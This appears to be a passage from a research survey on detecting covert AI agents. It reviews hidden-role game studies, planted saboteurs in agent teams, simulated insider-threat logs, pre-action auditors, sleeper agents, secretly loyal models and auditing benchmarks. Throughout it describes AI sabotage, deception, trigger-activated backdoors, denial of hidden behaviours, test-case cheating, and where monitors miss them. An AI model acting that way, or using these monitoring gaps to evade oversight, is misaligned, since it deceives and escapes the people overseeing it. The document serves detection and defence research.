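| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% | 52% |

Averaged over all the transcripts, the judge named at least one of the mafia 52% of the time in model games and 59% in human games. It named both 8% of the time in model games and 13% in human games, compared with 2% to 3% for random guesses. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models are better than people at this kind of deception.

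The data hardly support that conclusion. A gap of six or seven points could easily arise by chance with so few games, and on day 4 the judge did better on model games, although only 17 games lasted that long. The transcripts also differed greatly in length, averaging about 29,500 words for model games and 430 for human games, so the judge faced two different reading tasks. Kao and colleagues argue that length was not a problem because accuracy rose as the games went on, but later transcripts also contain more votes and victims. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can hide or detect.

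The judge saw speech and votes together, and its explanations mentioned both. For example, it noted that several players had voted for a suspect and that the suspect sounded defensive. These explanations don't establish which evidence it relied on, and Kao and colleagues did not test it on the votes alone.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, came closer to separating the two. They collected more than 80 games of Werewolf played by 48 people on a television programme, and gave 15 models the public record up to a chosen moment. GPT-5 was best at identifying who was on the opposing side, scoring 0.616 out of 1, while the weakest model scored 0.264. These scores have no obvious chance level for comparison, because the games used 15 different sets of rules.

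The models also had to vote, and the researchers compared each vote with that of the best player on the winning side. DeepSeek V3.2 matched that player 78% of the time. The match rate measures how closely a model follows skilled play, and a skilled player may vote for someone they know to be innocent. DeepSeek R1 matched 64% of the votes but scored only 0.434 at identifying opponents.

Song and colleagues replaced every speech with a neutral summary for six of the models. The combined score for votes and roles rose for five of them, by 1% to 7%. Tone and persuasive phrasing therefore seem not to have helped the models find the covert players, and may have misled some of them. But the summaries still reported what each player had claimed. None of these studies removed speech completely while keeping the moves and votes, so they can't show how well a judge would do with an action log alone.

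### What a single speech gives away

*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used only speech. Its data come from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. The 12 players in each game are four wolves, four ordinary villagers and four innocent players with special powers, such as the seer, who can check one player's side each night.

These special roles can make a detector's accuracy misleading. A seer talks about what the night's check revealed, while an ordinary villager has no such result to report. Cui and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could tell innocent special players from innocent villagers with 90% accuracy, and wolves from villagers with 88% accuracy. A high score may therefore show only that players with different jobs talk about different things, as the ten agents in the online shop also do.

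To reduce this problem, the researchers compared ordinary wolves only with ordinary villagers. Five language models each judged 480 individual speeches, half of them by wolves, after seeing two labelled examples of each role. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a judge that was 70% accurate on both roles assessed a team of ten with one covert member, about four in five of the agents it flagged would be innocent.

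Several of the language differences were fragile. Almost all of the wolves' apparent extra use of emotional words came from the Chinese word for "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Wolves also scored higher than villagers on words expressing both certainty and uncertainty. Human raters, who did not know the roles, found the wolves' speeches more emotional and more focused on the speaker, with more excessive self-defence and more effort to appear trustworthy.

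Even these differences may not be signs of lying. Wolves know who their teammates are, which could change how they talk even when they tell the truth, and Cui and colleagues did not check whether individual statements were false. The judges also had very little evidence, since each saw one speech at a time, without the votes or the rest of the game.

### What the rules give the observer

In most of these games, the players know how many of them are covert, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms when everyone is innocent. The AI Village contest was an exception because it used dice to keep the number uncertain. Other researchers could also keep it uncertain by including some games with no impostor and not telling the players which ones.

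Everyone in these games also expects to be deceived. Crewmates look for lies from the start, whereas colleagues usually assume good faith and may not check one another's claims against the log. This probably makes detection easier in a game. But players who expect scrutiny have more reason to be careful, and innocent players may act defensively because they know others are looking for someone to blame. It is hard to say which effect is larger without running the same task with and without a warning about deception.

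The most important difference is that players in these games know from the rules what the covert players want. A crewmate only has to infer who the impostor is. Bayesian Adversary Estimation depends on knowing the goal, because it measures suspicion by how much an action harms the team's score. Most of the saboteur's actions in the online shop help the team, so the method would treat them as evidence of innocence unless the observer already knew that the saboteur wanted a weakness in the login page.

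## Planted saboteurs among language-model agents

Unlike players in a hidden-role game, colleagues at work usually don't know whether somebody is working against them or what that person wants. Some researchers have recreated this situation by giving secret instructions to one agent on a team of language-model agents doing ordinary work. The researchers know which agent is covert, but the other agents don't. Related studies simulate a whole company's records and test whether a detector can find the employees who misbehaved.

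### Four kinds of sabotage

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, built small teams of agents that worked on a problem together and gave a joint answer. Every agent ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini. One agent, chosen at random, had instructions to spoil the work while appearing helpful, in one of four ways:

- arguing for an answer that is defensible but worse than the best one;
- steering the team towards a slightly different problem;
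- presenting false information as established fact;
- slowing the team down with unnecessary detail and checks.

The researchers organised the teams in three ways. Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out the work and collected the results. Members of decentralised teams discussed the problem as equals and voted. In layered teams, a senior agent divided up the problem, specialists solved the parts, and another agent checked and combined their answers. The teams worked on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set each of problems in school mathematics, arithmetic, programming and short biographies.

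The sabotage often worked. In decentralised teams, changing the problem cut the success rate in programming from 84% to 51%, and false information cut accuracy on the biographies from 70% to 45%. Delay usually lowered accuracy by only a few points, but it increased the amount of text the team processed by 15% to 83%.

### Personality scores and an interrogation

To find the saboteur, Xie and colleagues developed AgentXposed. A language model first rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, based on its role and early messages. The traits come from HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. AgentXposed updates the ratings as the discussion continues. If an agent's ratings have moved by more than one point on average, AgentXposed starts questioning that agent, using ideas from the Reid technique, a criminal interrogation method, and basing each question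 on what the agent has said so far. The final judgement depends on how far the agent's ratings have moved.

The questions make this a form of probing, not passive observation. The published scores cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how well an observer would do by reading the log alone. The table gives the F1 scores (100% is perfect).

| Type of sabotage | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
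|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior answer | 80.5% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Changed problem | 74.2% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| False information | 73.0% | 71.1% | 72.5% |
| Delay | 70.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |

For comparison, accusing every member of a three-agent team with one saboteur would give an F1 of 50%. Cruder saboteurs, which either stated blatant falsehoods or had an openly malicious personality, were much easier to detect, with scores above 89% in centralised teams.

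The test compared versions of the same method that used different personality models. HEXACO scored between 2 and 12 points higher than the Myers-Briggs types and between 6 and 15 points higher than the Big Five traits. This suggests that HEXACO is the best of the three for this purpose, but it doesn't show that personality is worth measuring. Delay was the hardest type of sabotage to detect with AgentXposed, although its effect was obvious in the log. It made decentralised teams process 68% more text on the questions used for the detection test. Counting each agent's words might have worked better, although some innocent agents are wordy too.

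Measuring changes in personality also requires a period of honest behaviour for comparison. An agent that sabotages from its first message may seem consistent.

Xie and colleagues tested detection on only one of the six problem sets, the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and only on teams that contained a saboteur. The scores therefore measure how well the method identifies a saboteur when one is present, not how often it would accuse someone in an entirely innocent team. Acting on a correct accusation can also hurt performance. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the saboteur from programming teams, perhaps because the team had lost a useful worker.

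### One mole in a company of 100

In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) hid one covert agent, called the mole, in a simulated company of 100 employees. One small language model played all of them. The mole's secret goal was to smuggle out information. The company had four departments and five chat channels. In each of 100 rounds, every employee read the recent messages it had access to, posted one of its own, and reported its stress level and the kind of work it was doing. It could also name a colleague it suspected.

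Some moles were naive and had only the secret goal. Others also had instructions to be cautious and unremarkable. The secret instructions took effect in round 30. Ferrel also varied whether employees judged alone or could see whom their colleagues suspected and adjust their own views. These choices gave four conditions, and a fifth had no mole. Ferrel pre-registered the study, committing to the predictions and statistical tests before collecting any data.

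Ferrel ran each condition 20 times, and 95 of the 100 runs were valid. Four of the invalid runs ended early. In the fifth, a scripted event happened to fire the mole before it received its secret instructions.

The simulated company's monitoring software ranked all employees by how suspicious their behaviour was. In the 19 valid runs with a naive mole and employees who judged alone, the mole's median rank was 51 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 25 to 66), about what random ranking would produce.

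The mole may have left very little to detect. Its goal was to smuggle out information, but its turn consisted of a chat message and a few reports about itself, with no step in which it copied or sent a file. If its messages and reports resembled everyone else's, the Bhattacharyya distance between the mole and an innocent employee would have been close to zero, and no ranking based on those messages and reports could have worked.

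Telling the mole to be cautious made no detectable difference to its rank. Across valid pairs of runs, it shifted the rank by an average of 1.2 places when employees judged alone and 4.6 places when they shared suspicions. Ferrel treats this as evidence that cautious and naive moles are equivalent, because both averages are within a margin of five places set in advance. However, the confidence intervals run from about −16 to +10 places and from −16 to +6, so a shift much larger than the margin is still possible. A planned analysis of only the runs where the mole had convincingly followed its instructions gave an average of 6 places, just outside the margin. A cautious mole also had little suspicion to avoid, since the software couldn't detect a naive one.

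### Were the moles less suspected than innocent employees?

Colleagues suspected cautious moles less than innocent employees, the opposite of what Ferrel had predicted. In round 60, the median mole had no accusers and the median innocent employee had two. The difference was large (Cliff's delta −0.694, 95% confidence interval −0.855 to −0.519). Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 if neither group tends to score higher. It equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so ranking employees by their number of accusers would identify moles with an AUROC of about 0.15, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

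An observer could exploit such a consistent error by suspecting the employees with the fewest accusers, which would give an AUROC of 0.85. But this would work only if moles had fewer accusers than the innocent employees in their own company, and Ferrel compared them only with 20 innocent employees from runs without a mole. Perhaps employees in the runs with a mole were less suspicious of everyone, for some reason unrelated to how the mole behaved. That would also fit the mole's unremarkable rank of 51. Ferrel has released the raw data, so other researchers could compare each mole with its 99 colleagues.

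The comparison also doesn't show that caution reduced suspicion of the moles. Ferrel describes the result as a finding about cautious moles, but 20 of the 40 moles were naive. Ferrel suggests that cautious moles do the same kinds of suspicious things as naive ones, but less often. Testing this would require separate results for the two groups.

Ferrel also concludes that sharing suspicions among colleagues can backfire when the insider is careful. But every mole in the comparison came from a run in which employees judged alone, so the result is not evidence about the effect of sharing suspicions.

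Another complication is that the accusers were counted ten rounds after a news event in round 50, which put the company into crisis mode and required everyone to write in a fixed format. Ferrel read samples of the cautious moles' messages to check whether the moles were behaving as instructed, and 23 of the 40 runs failed. Ferrel blames the fixed format for making caution hard to recognise, but was the only rater.

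Ferrel acknowledges how artificial the simulated company was. One of the pre-registered tests used the Gini coefficient to compare how unevenly communication was distributed in the simulation and in a network of real emails from the energy company Enron. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if a few have nearly everything. It was 0.21 in the simulation and 0.73 at Enron, a gap five times the maximum Ferrel had set for the simulation to count as realistic. Suspicion may spread very differently in a company where a few people handle most of the communication. Ferrel published the results before finishing a planned check with a second language model.

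The study is good evidence that a mole can go undetected by one monitoring system in one artificial company, but weak evidence that covert agents generally attract less suspicion than innocent ones.

### Checking actions before they happen

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that can check an agent's next action before the agent carries it out. Because having a language model check every action is expensive, the system works in two stages. Simple rules first pick out actions that might be harmful, such as sending data to an outside address shortly after reading something sensitive. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reads the agent's recent history and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

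The auditor receives a description of the task and a trace that includes the agent's messages, written reasoning and actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also improves the rules and the auditor's instructions by analysing past mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on recordings from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks with simulated colleagues. They kept only the recordings that two separate methods agreed were safe or agreed were unsafe. The final test used 149 of these, 81 of them unsafe, from tasks not used to tune the system.

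| Auditing method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules first, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules first, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than checking every action. It also flagged half as many safe runs, but missed more of the unsafe ones. Checking every action caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of these, the rules had skipped the revealing action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, for which the log recorded only the number of the item clicked, so the rules could not detect what the agent had done.

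Some of the successes are doubtful too. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned system flagged, Zhang and colleagues counted 14 as detections only because the auditor's built-in safety restrictions made it refuse to read the trace. In one case, the cause was the word "silently" in an instruction to take screenshots, and the auditor accepted the trace once they removed the word. Without the refusals, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. The audit stopped at each refusal, and the auditor might have flagged some of those runs later if it had continued.

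The false positive rate also varied between tests. In an earlier trial on 74 other recordings, the tuned system flagged 24% of safe runs, four times the rate in the final test. Even at the lower rate, if one run in 100 were unsafe, only about 11% of the flagged runs would be unsafe.

Most of this evidence concerns harm in general, not covert objectives. Some agents in the benchmark were following a malicious request, while others were careless with an innocent one. In a second test, which is closer to the online shop, Zhang and colleagues built a small team in which a compromised agent tried to get another agent to destroy a data store by calling it routine maintenance. In another team, an outside attacker tried to extract a secret key. The system flagged all ten attacks on each team and none of the ten normal runs.

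These tests were probably too easy. In the data store scenario, the simple rules never selected an action from a normal run, so they could have separated the attacks from normal runs without the language model. Real maintenance agents sometimes delete data for good reasons, and Zhang and colleagues say that future tests should include legitimate sensitive operations. Ten attacks per team is also a small number. A detector that caught only 75% of attacks would catch all ten about once in 18 tries.

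Stopping a harmful action is also easier than identifying who is behind it. In the data store scenario, the colleague who would run the command is innocent. Zhang and colleagues give another example, in which a phishing email misleads one agent, which then misleads a second into trying to add the sender to a list of trusted addresses. The system blocks the change and isolates the second agent. This prevents the harm, but the isolated agent was only acting on what its colleague had told it.

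### Simulated company logs

Companies have long tried to detect employees who steal data or sabotage systems, but they rarely share their logs, so researchers have relied on artificial ones, especially the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents to create a more realistic alternative. It simulated a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. The agents held meetings, wrote emails and edited files, and some carried out one of 15 types of attack based on real cases. Five security experts rated the logs' realism at 4.20 out of 5, compared with 1.78 for CERT.

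Yu and colleagues trained four existing detectors on labelled examples of normal and malicious days, then tested them on classifying each employee's activity for each day. According to the abstract, the detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the new logs and 0.99 on CERT, but the figures in the results section average about 0.76 and 0.93. In both sets of figures, the detectors scored lower on the new logs, which are more realistic.

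All four detectors failed on the new logs when trained on CERT. Three of them flagged every case, which gave them an F1 score of 0.46 because 30% of the test cases were malicious. The fourth, DS-IID, did no better, but when trained on any one of the three new companies, it scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on the other two and on CERT. Part of the difficulty is that normal behaviour varies so much. For example, when Yu and colleagues ran the simulation with a DeepSeek model, innocent employees often worked late because they couldn't agree that a document was finished. A detector trained to treat late work as a warning sign would have flagged them.

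Not everyone behind these attacks had a covert objective. Some were outsiders using stolen passwords, and others were employees who leaked data by accident.

In *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), an ordinary program decides everything that happens in a simulated company, and language models only write the text of messages and documents. This prevents the resulting logs from contradicting one another. The logs cover 51 days and contain 2,904 records, of which 106 are traces of misconduct.

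Flynt gave the logs to ten language models, which first picked out suspicious employees week by week and then investigated each one in detail. The main test had two culprits. Tasha, a disgruntled employee, looked at other departments' work and logged in at odd hours. Jax copied files over several days, compressed them and moved them out of the company. Jax also tricked a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account.

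All ten models identified both culprits, but eight of them also accused Chris. Those eight noted the strange login and connected it to Jax's phone call, but still treated it as evidence against Chris, whose account it was. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris. Opus pointed out that the login involved a device and a security method that Chris never used, and that Chris had carried on working normally that day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also noted Chris's normal logins but did not draw the same conclusion.

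When the models examined a period before any misconduct had begun, most wrongly flagged about 2% of the employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 out of 48 (81%). It too found both culprits in the main test, as would be expected of a model that flagged almost everyone.

The models had a lot of help from their instructions, which defined the kinds of misconduct to look for, and from the logs, which contained clues that real logs would probably lack. For instance, the record of Jax's final file transfer included the day the copying had started, and records of suspicious logins included a note that no other activity should be expected to follow. All the results also come from one simulated company, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would find other insiders.

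### What each observer had to work with

The scores in these studies measure different things, so they don't show which detector is best. Much of the variation in scores comes from differences in the information the observers had.

| Study | What the observer had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Messages, then answers to questions | F1 of 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Ferrel | Chat activity and self-reports | Naive mole ranked 51st of 100 |
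| Zhang and colleagues | Actions, messages, reasoning and the task | 73% of unsafe runs and 6% of safe runs flagged |
| Yu and colleagues | Daily activity, with labelled examples of attacks | F1 of 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Flynt | Company logs, definitions of misconduct and built-in clues | Both culprits found, but eight of ten models accused a victim |

The most important difference between these experiments is probably whether the log contained a harmful act. Jax's file transfers and the command to destroy a data store are hard to miss once an observer looks at them. Ferrel's mole had little more than a motive, and its chat messages could have looked the same as the other employees'. In the online shop, the eleven edited lines would be in the log, and a rule that selected every change to the login code would send them to the auditor, who would then have to tell the weakness from an honest repair.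 None of these experiments isolates that problem, although the ones with agents that argued for inferior answers come close.

Knowing what the misconduct will look like also helps. Yu and colleagues' detectors did fairly well with labelled examples from the same company but were useless with examples from CERT. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested 25 detectors on the logs of agent teams solving puzzles, and found that detecting innocent mistakes also relied heavily on labelled examples. Mistakes that set off a chain of later errors were among the hardest to detect, so the agent that started the trouble may be harder to identify than the agents it misled.

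Covert cases were also unrealistically common in most of the tests. More than half of the recordings in Zhang and colleagues' final test were unsafe, and 30% of the cases in Yu and colleagues' test of the CERT-trained detectors were malicious. Ferrel's company, with one mole among 100 employees, was closer to what an observer might face in practice, and it produced the worst result. The low base rate can't explain the mole's average rank, though, because a good detector would put a lone mole near the top of the list.

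Reading the agents' internal activations can give much better results. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, which compares an agent's activations with those from normal runs, had an average F1 score of 0.94 when agents took turns in rounds and 0.93 when they worked at their own pace. A detector that used the agents' messages and the pattern of who talked to whom scored about 0.72 in the first case and below 0.5 in the second. About 50 recordings of normal behaviour were enough for the activation detector to work well.

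However, attackers had corrupted these agents through false information in their prompts, tools or memories, so they were not quite planted saboteurs. As many as 40% of a team could be affected. The detector may partly have been responding to the hostile text an agent had just read, in which case it might do worse against an agent that simply has a different goal. An observer also needs access to the model's internals to use the detector.

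## Models whose hidden objective waits for a trigger

Most of the planted saboteurs had their secret instructions in a prompt, where anyone who could read it would find them. A sleeper agent is a language model that acquired its hidden objective in training rather than from a prompt, and it behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In 2024, Anthropic described one that writes sound code when its prompt gives the year as 2023. When the prompt gives the year as 2024, its code looks much the same but contains a security weakness. A sleeper agent like this in the online shop would maintain the login page properly until the date in its prompt reached 2024.

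The model came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training did not remove such behaviour. According to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the hidden behaviour survived training on examples of good answers and training that rewards the answers people prefer. It even survived adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training can teach the model to hide its trigger, so passing the developers' tests afterwards is weak evidence that the model is safe.

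### What an earlier log can show

If a sleeper behaves exactly like an innocent model until the trigger appears, an observer cannot identify it from earlier logs, however many there are. A longer log helps only because the trigger is more likely to appear in it. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, the log must cover about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of containing it at least once. If the trigger is a future date, or a phrase that only an attacker knows, logs of past work may never contain it.

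Comparing agents with each other can also fail. If all ten agents in the shop run the same sleeper model, they all have the covert objective, so none differs from the others in this respect.

But this limit applies only if, when the trigger is absent, the model behaves exactly as it would without the hidden objective. Giving a model a hidden objective changes some of its parameters, which may slightly alter its behaviour even without the trigger.

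### How close to identical real models are

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured the difference for models with a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says such a loyalty may have a narrow trigger or may operate continuously, with the model judging when to act. A broad loyalty gives an observer more chances to notice it.

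Lamerton and Roger studied models of three sizes with a narrow loyalty to one politician. The models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions on the politician's behalf, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

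They compared each model with the original using relative entropy, which Li and colleagues also use to compare an agent's log with normal behaviour. On ordinary conversations it was between 0.0019 and 0.0052 nats per token (a nat is the unit of relative entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms). By a normal approximation, even this small difference would let an observer who knew the probability each model would assign to every token tell with 99% accuracy which of the two had written a text, after roughly 2,000 to 6,000 tokens.

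Even so, a model can differ from the original without having a covert objective. Companies often retrain models for harmless reasons, such as to improve their manners or teach them about a product, and this changes their probabilities too. Lamerton and Roger, for example, tested three other versions of the medium-sized model, trained on data with a much smaller share of harmful examples. These versions differed from the original about five times as much as the main one did, presumably because they had far more training on ordinary conversations, yet they were harder to catch.

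The two researchers tried five prompting methods to expose the loyalty, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer. They also varied what the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate, main models | Highest detection rate, diluted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
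| The condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% | 3% |

Each rate comes from only 30 answers, so the 17% represents five answers, and the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 34%. The zeros are more convincing because together they cover 3,150 answers with no detections. However, each technique used only ten prompts at each level of knowledge, and better prompts might have produced more detections.

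Petri, a language-model agent that conducts test conversations, also failed to distinguish loyal models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before it was trained to be loyal. An auditor without the original model for comparison might therefore wrongly conclude that a model had been trained to be loyal.

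Comparing the model's loyalty to different politicians is more informative. When the auditor knew the condition, the medium-sized model showed loyalty to its own politician in 18% of answers and to each of four others in 4% to 8%. An auditor could in theory repeat this comparison for every plausible pair of principal and trigger. With 50 principals, 50 triggers and 20 conversations per pair, testing one suspect would take 50,000 conversations.

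Inspecting the training data was more promising than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying 100 random training conversations from each mixture were. Where one conversation in eight was harmful, seven got the worst rating, and five of those were harmful. Where one in 32 was harmful, three got the worst rating, and one of those was harmful. The samples are tiny, and a shop owner who hires an agent rarely gets to see its training data.

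### Questioning a model that will not confess

Lamerton and Roger tested a single type of loyalty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it usually denies. Some of the behaviours have a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. Other behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers.

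The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect, choose the suspect's standing instructions and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri | 30.9% |
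| Altering the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Starting the suspect's answers for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the suspect write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the suspect continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to the suspect's internals. In each, a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the suspect's responses. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. For example, in two-thirds of the audits where the auditor could make the suspect continue plain text, it never did.

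Making the suspect write the user's messages was especially good at exposing the trigger in the feedback example. The suspect invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the auditor to test how the suspect treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another, but it rarely succeeded with chat alone.

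More evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One suspect cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A tool that reads activations showed the suspect representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Altering the suspect's activations to make it more honest led it to admit to faults it did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

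Success also depended a lot on how the researchers had trained the suspect. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The rate fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. On this second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real covert agent would resemble, so a tool's overall average is a poor forecast of its success against one.

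All 56 models in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so it can't be used to measure a false positive rate. In a smaller test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) gave a human auditor three models that sabotaged work for Anthropic but mostly behaved normally elsewhere, and two that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and the auditor had two hours to judge all five models. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two models.

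The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three models. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this disappeared in averages over thousands of transcripts, many with unrelated odd behaviour. The human found the other two models by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

These saboteurs were easier to catch than a model that waits for a secret phrase. They had not been trained to conceal what they did, some stated their goal in their written reasoning, and the auditor could recreate the trigger by giving them the company's work to do.

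### A hidden intention in harmless answers

All of these audits probe the model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a passive observer could find any trace of a hidden intention in harmless answers.

Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave short answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram discarded any answer that seemed harmful or unusual. To judge the rest, Amram used a base model, which is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant. The base model calculates how probable each answer x is after two different descriptions of the assistant, A (secretly wants to harm the user) and B (simply answers questions):

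Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive score favours the hidden intention, but one answer is weak evidence. For instance, an answer from the secretly harmful model about sharing confidential information scored 1.1, which makes it about three times as probable under a description of secret harm as under one of secret friendship, the alternative in that comparison. Adding up the scores of 30 answers distinguished the secretly harmful model from one without secret instructions with an AUROC of 0.94. When Amram instead asked language models which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written them scored 0.36, both below chance.

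The evidence accumulates much as sampling theory predicts. In a related test, Amram used lists of numbers from a model told to love owls and a model told to love trains. One list gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 30 lists gave 0.96, close to the 0.95 or so expected from 30 independent pieces of evidence as strong as the first.

So an agent can behave differently from an innocent one even when it does nothing wrong. The observer doesn't need the supplier's own model, since a base model from another company scored 0.82 on the same harmless answers. This would suit a shop owner with agents from ten suppliers, but the owner would have to guess the intention in advance, as in goal recognition. Given 30 answers and six possible sets of instructions, the base model chose the right set 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

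Vague descriptions worked badly. One that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one, but it also perfectly separated the owl-lover, which had nothing to hide. Amram concludes that this description mostly detects whether a model has special instructions of any kind, and every agent in the shop has them.

The secret intention was also in the model's prompt the whole time, whereas a sleeper's objective comes from training. Amram did train new models on the secretly harmful model's harmless answers, without giving them secret instructions. The method distinguished these from models trained on ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but they were no more harmful than the others when they had the opportunity. The base model may have been detecting a writing style that remained without the intention behind it. An observer who treated that style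 as proof of a covert objective could wrongly accuse a model that has none.

### Retraining the suspect

An observer who can alter a copy of the agent can also test it for a hidden behaviour by finetuning. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it openly.

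Kane and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In each pair, only one model had a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious safety warnings, and it showed the habit only when its prompt said nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attempts to expose the habit, with 100 answers from each model per attempt, found no difference within any pair. When the researchers retrained 5% of the parameters, the model with the habit adopted it more strongly than the other model in all five pairs, even though the training examples did not contain the trigger.

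If the share of parameters retrained is too small, neither model learns anything, and if it is too large, both learn the behaviour equally well. To compare behaviours that differ in difficulty, the researchers divide the score after limited retraining by the score after full retraining. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, occasionally claims to have run code when it hasn't, and its ratio for this behaviour was 0.64. The ratio was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model.

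This avoids the logical limit because the observer does not need to wait for the trigger or know what it is. Locking the login code would serve the same purpose. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original, using examples that were only related to each hidden behaviour.

The method requires examples of the right kind of misbehaviour and does not reveal the trigger. One of the five habits, leaving a list of tasks unfinished, was hard to teach even to the model that already had it, so it did not stand out when the researchers compared the five models with one another without an innocent partner for reference. Kane and colleagues do not give error rates, so it is unclear how often the method would flag a model that was merely quick to learn.

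### Activations just before the act

Anthropic's 2024 post tested whether a sleeper's activations reveal what it is about to do. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, recorded its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay along this direction before the model began to answer.

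This simple probe predicted which prompts would make the model misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, although the researchers built it without using any information about the trigger. It gave low scores to 2024 prompts that did not ask for code, which the model answered honestly, so it was not just recognising the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the trigger changed these models' activations so much that almost any reasonable method would detect it. Anthropic warns that this large change may be an artefact of how the researchers made the models.

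The high score applies only to prompts that contain the trigger. On prompts without it, the sleeper model's activations looked safe, which correctly predicted its behaviour on those prompts but did not help identify it as a sleeper.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search a separate set for prompts where the two models' activations still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be largest near the trigger. In one case the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and prompts on related subjects also produced unusually large differences, which an investigator could use to narrow the search.

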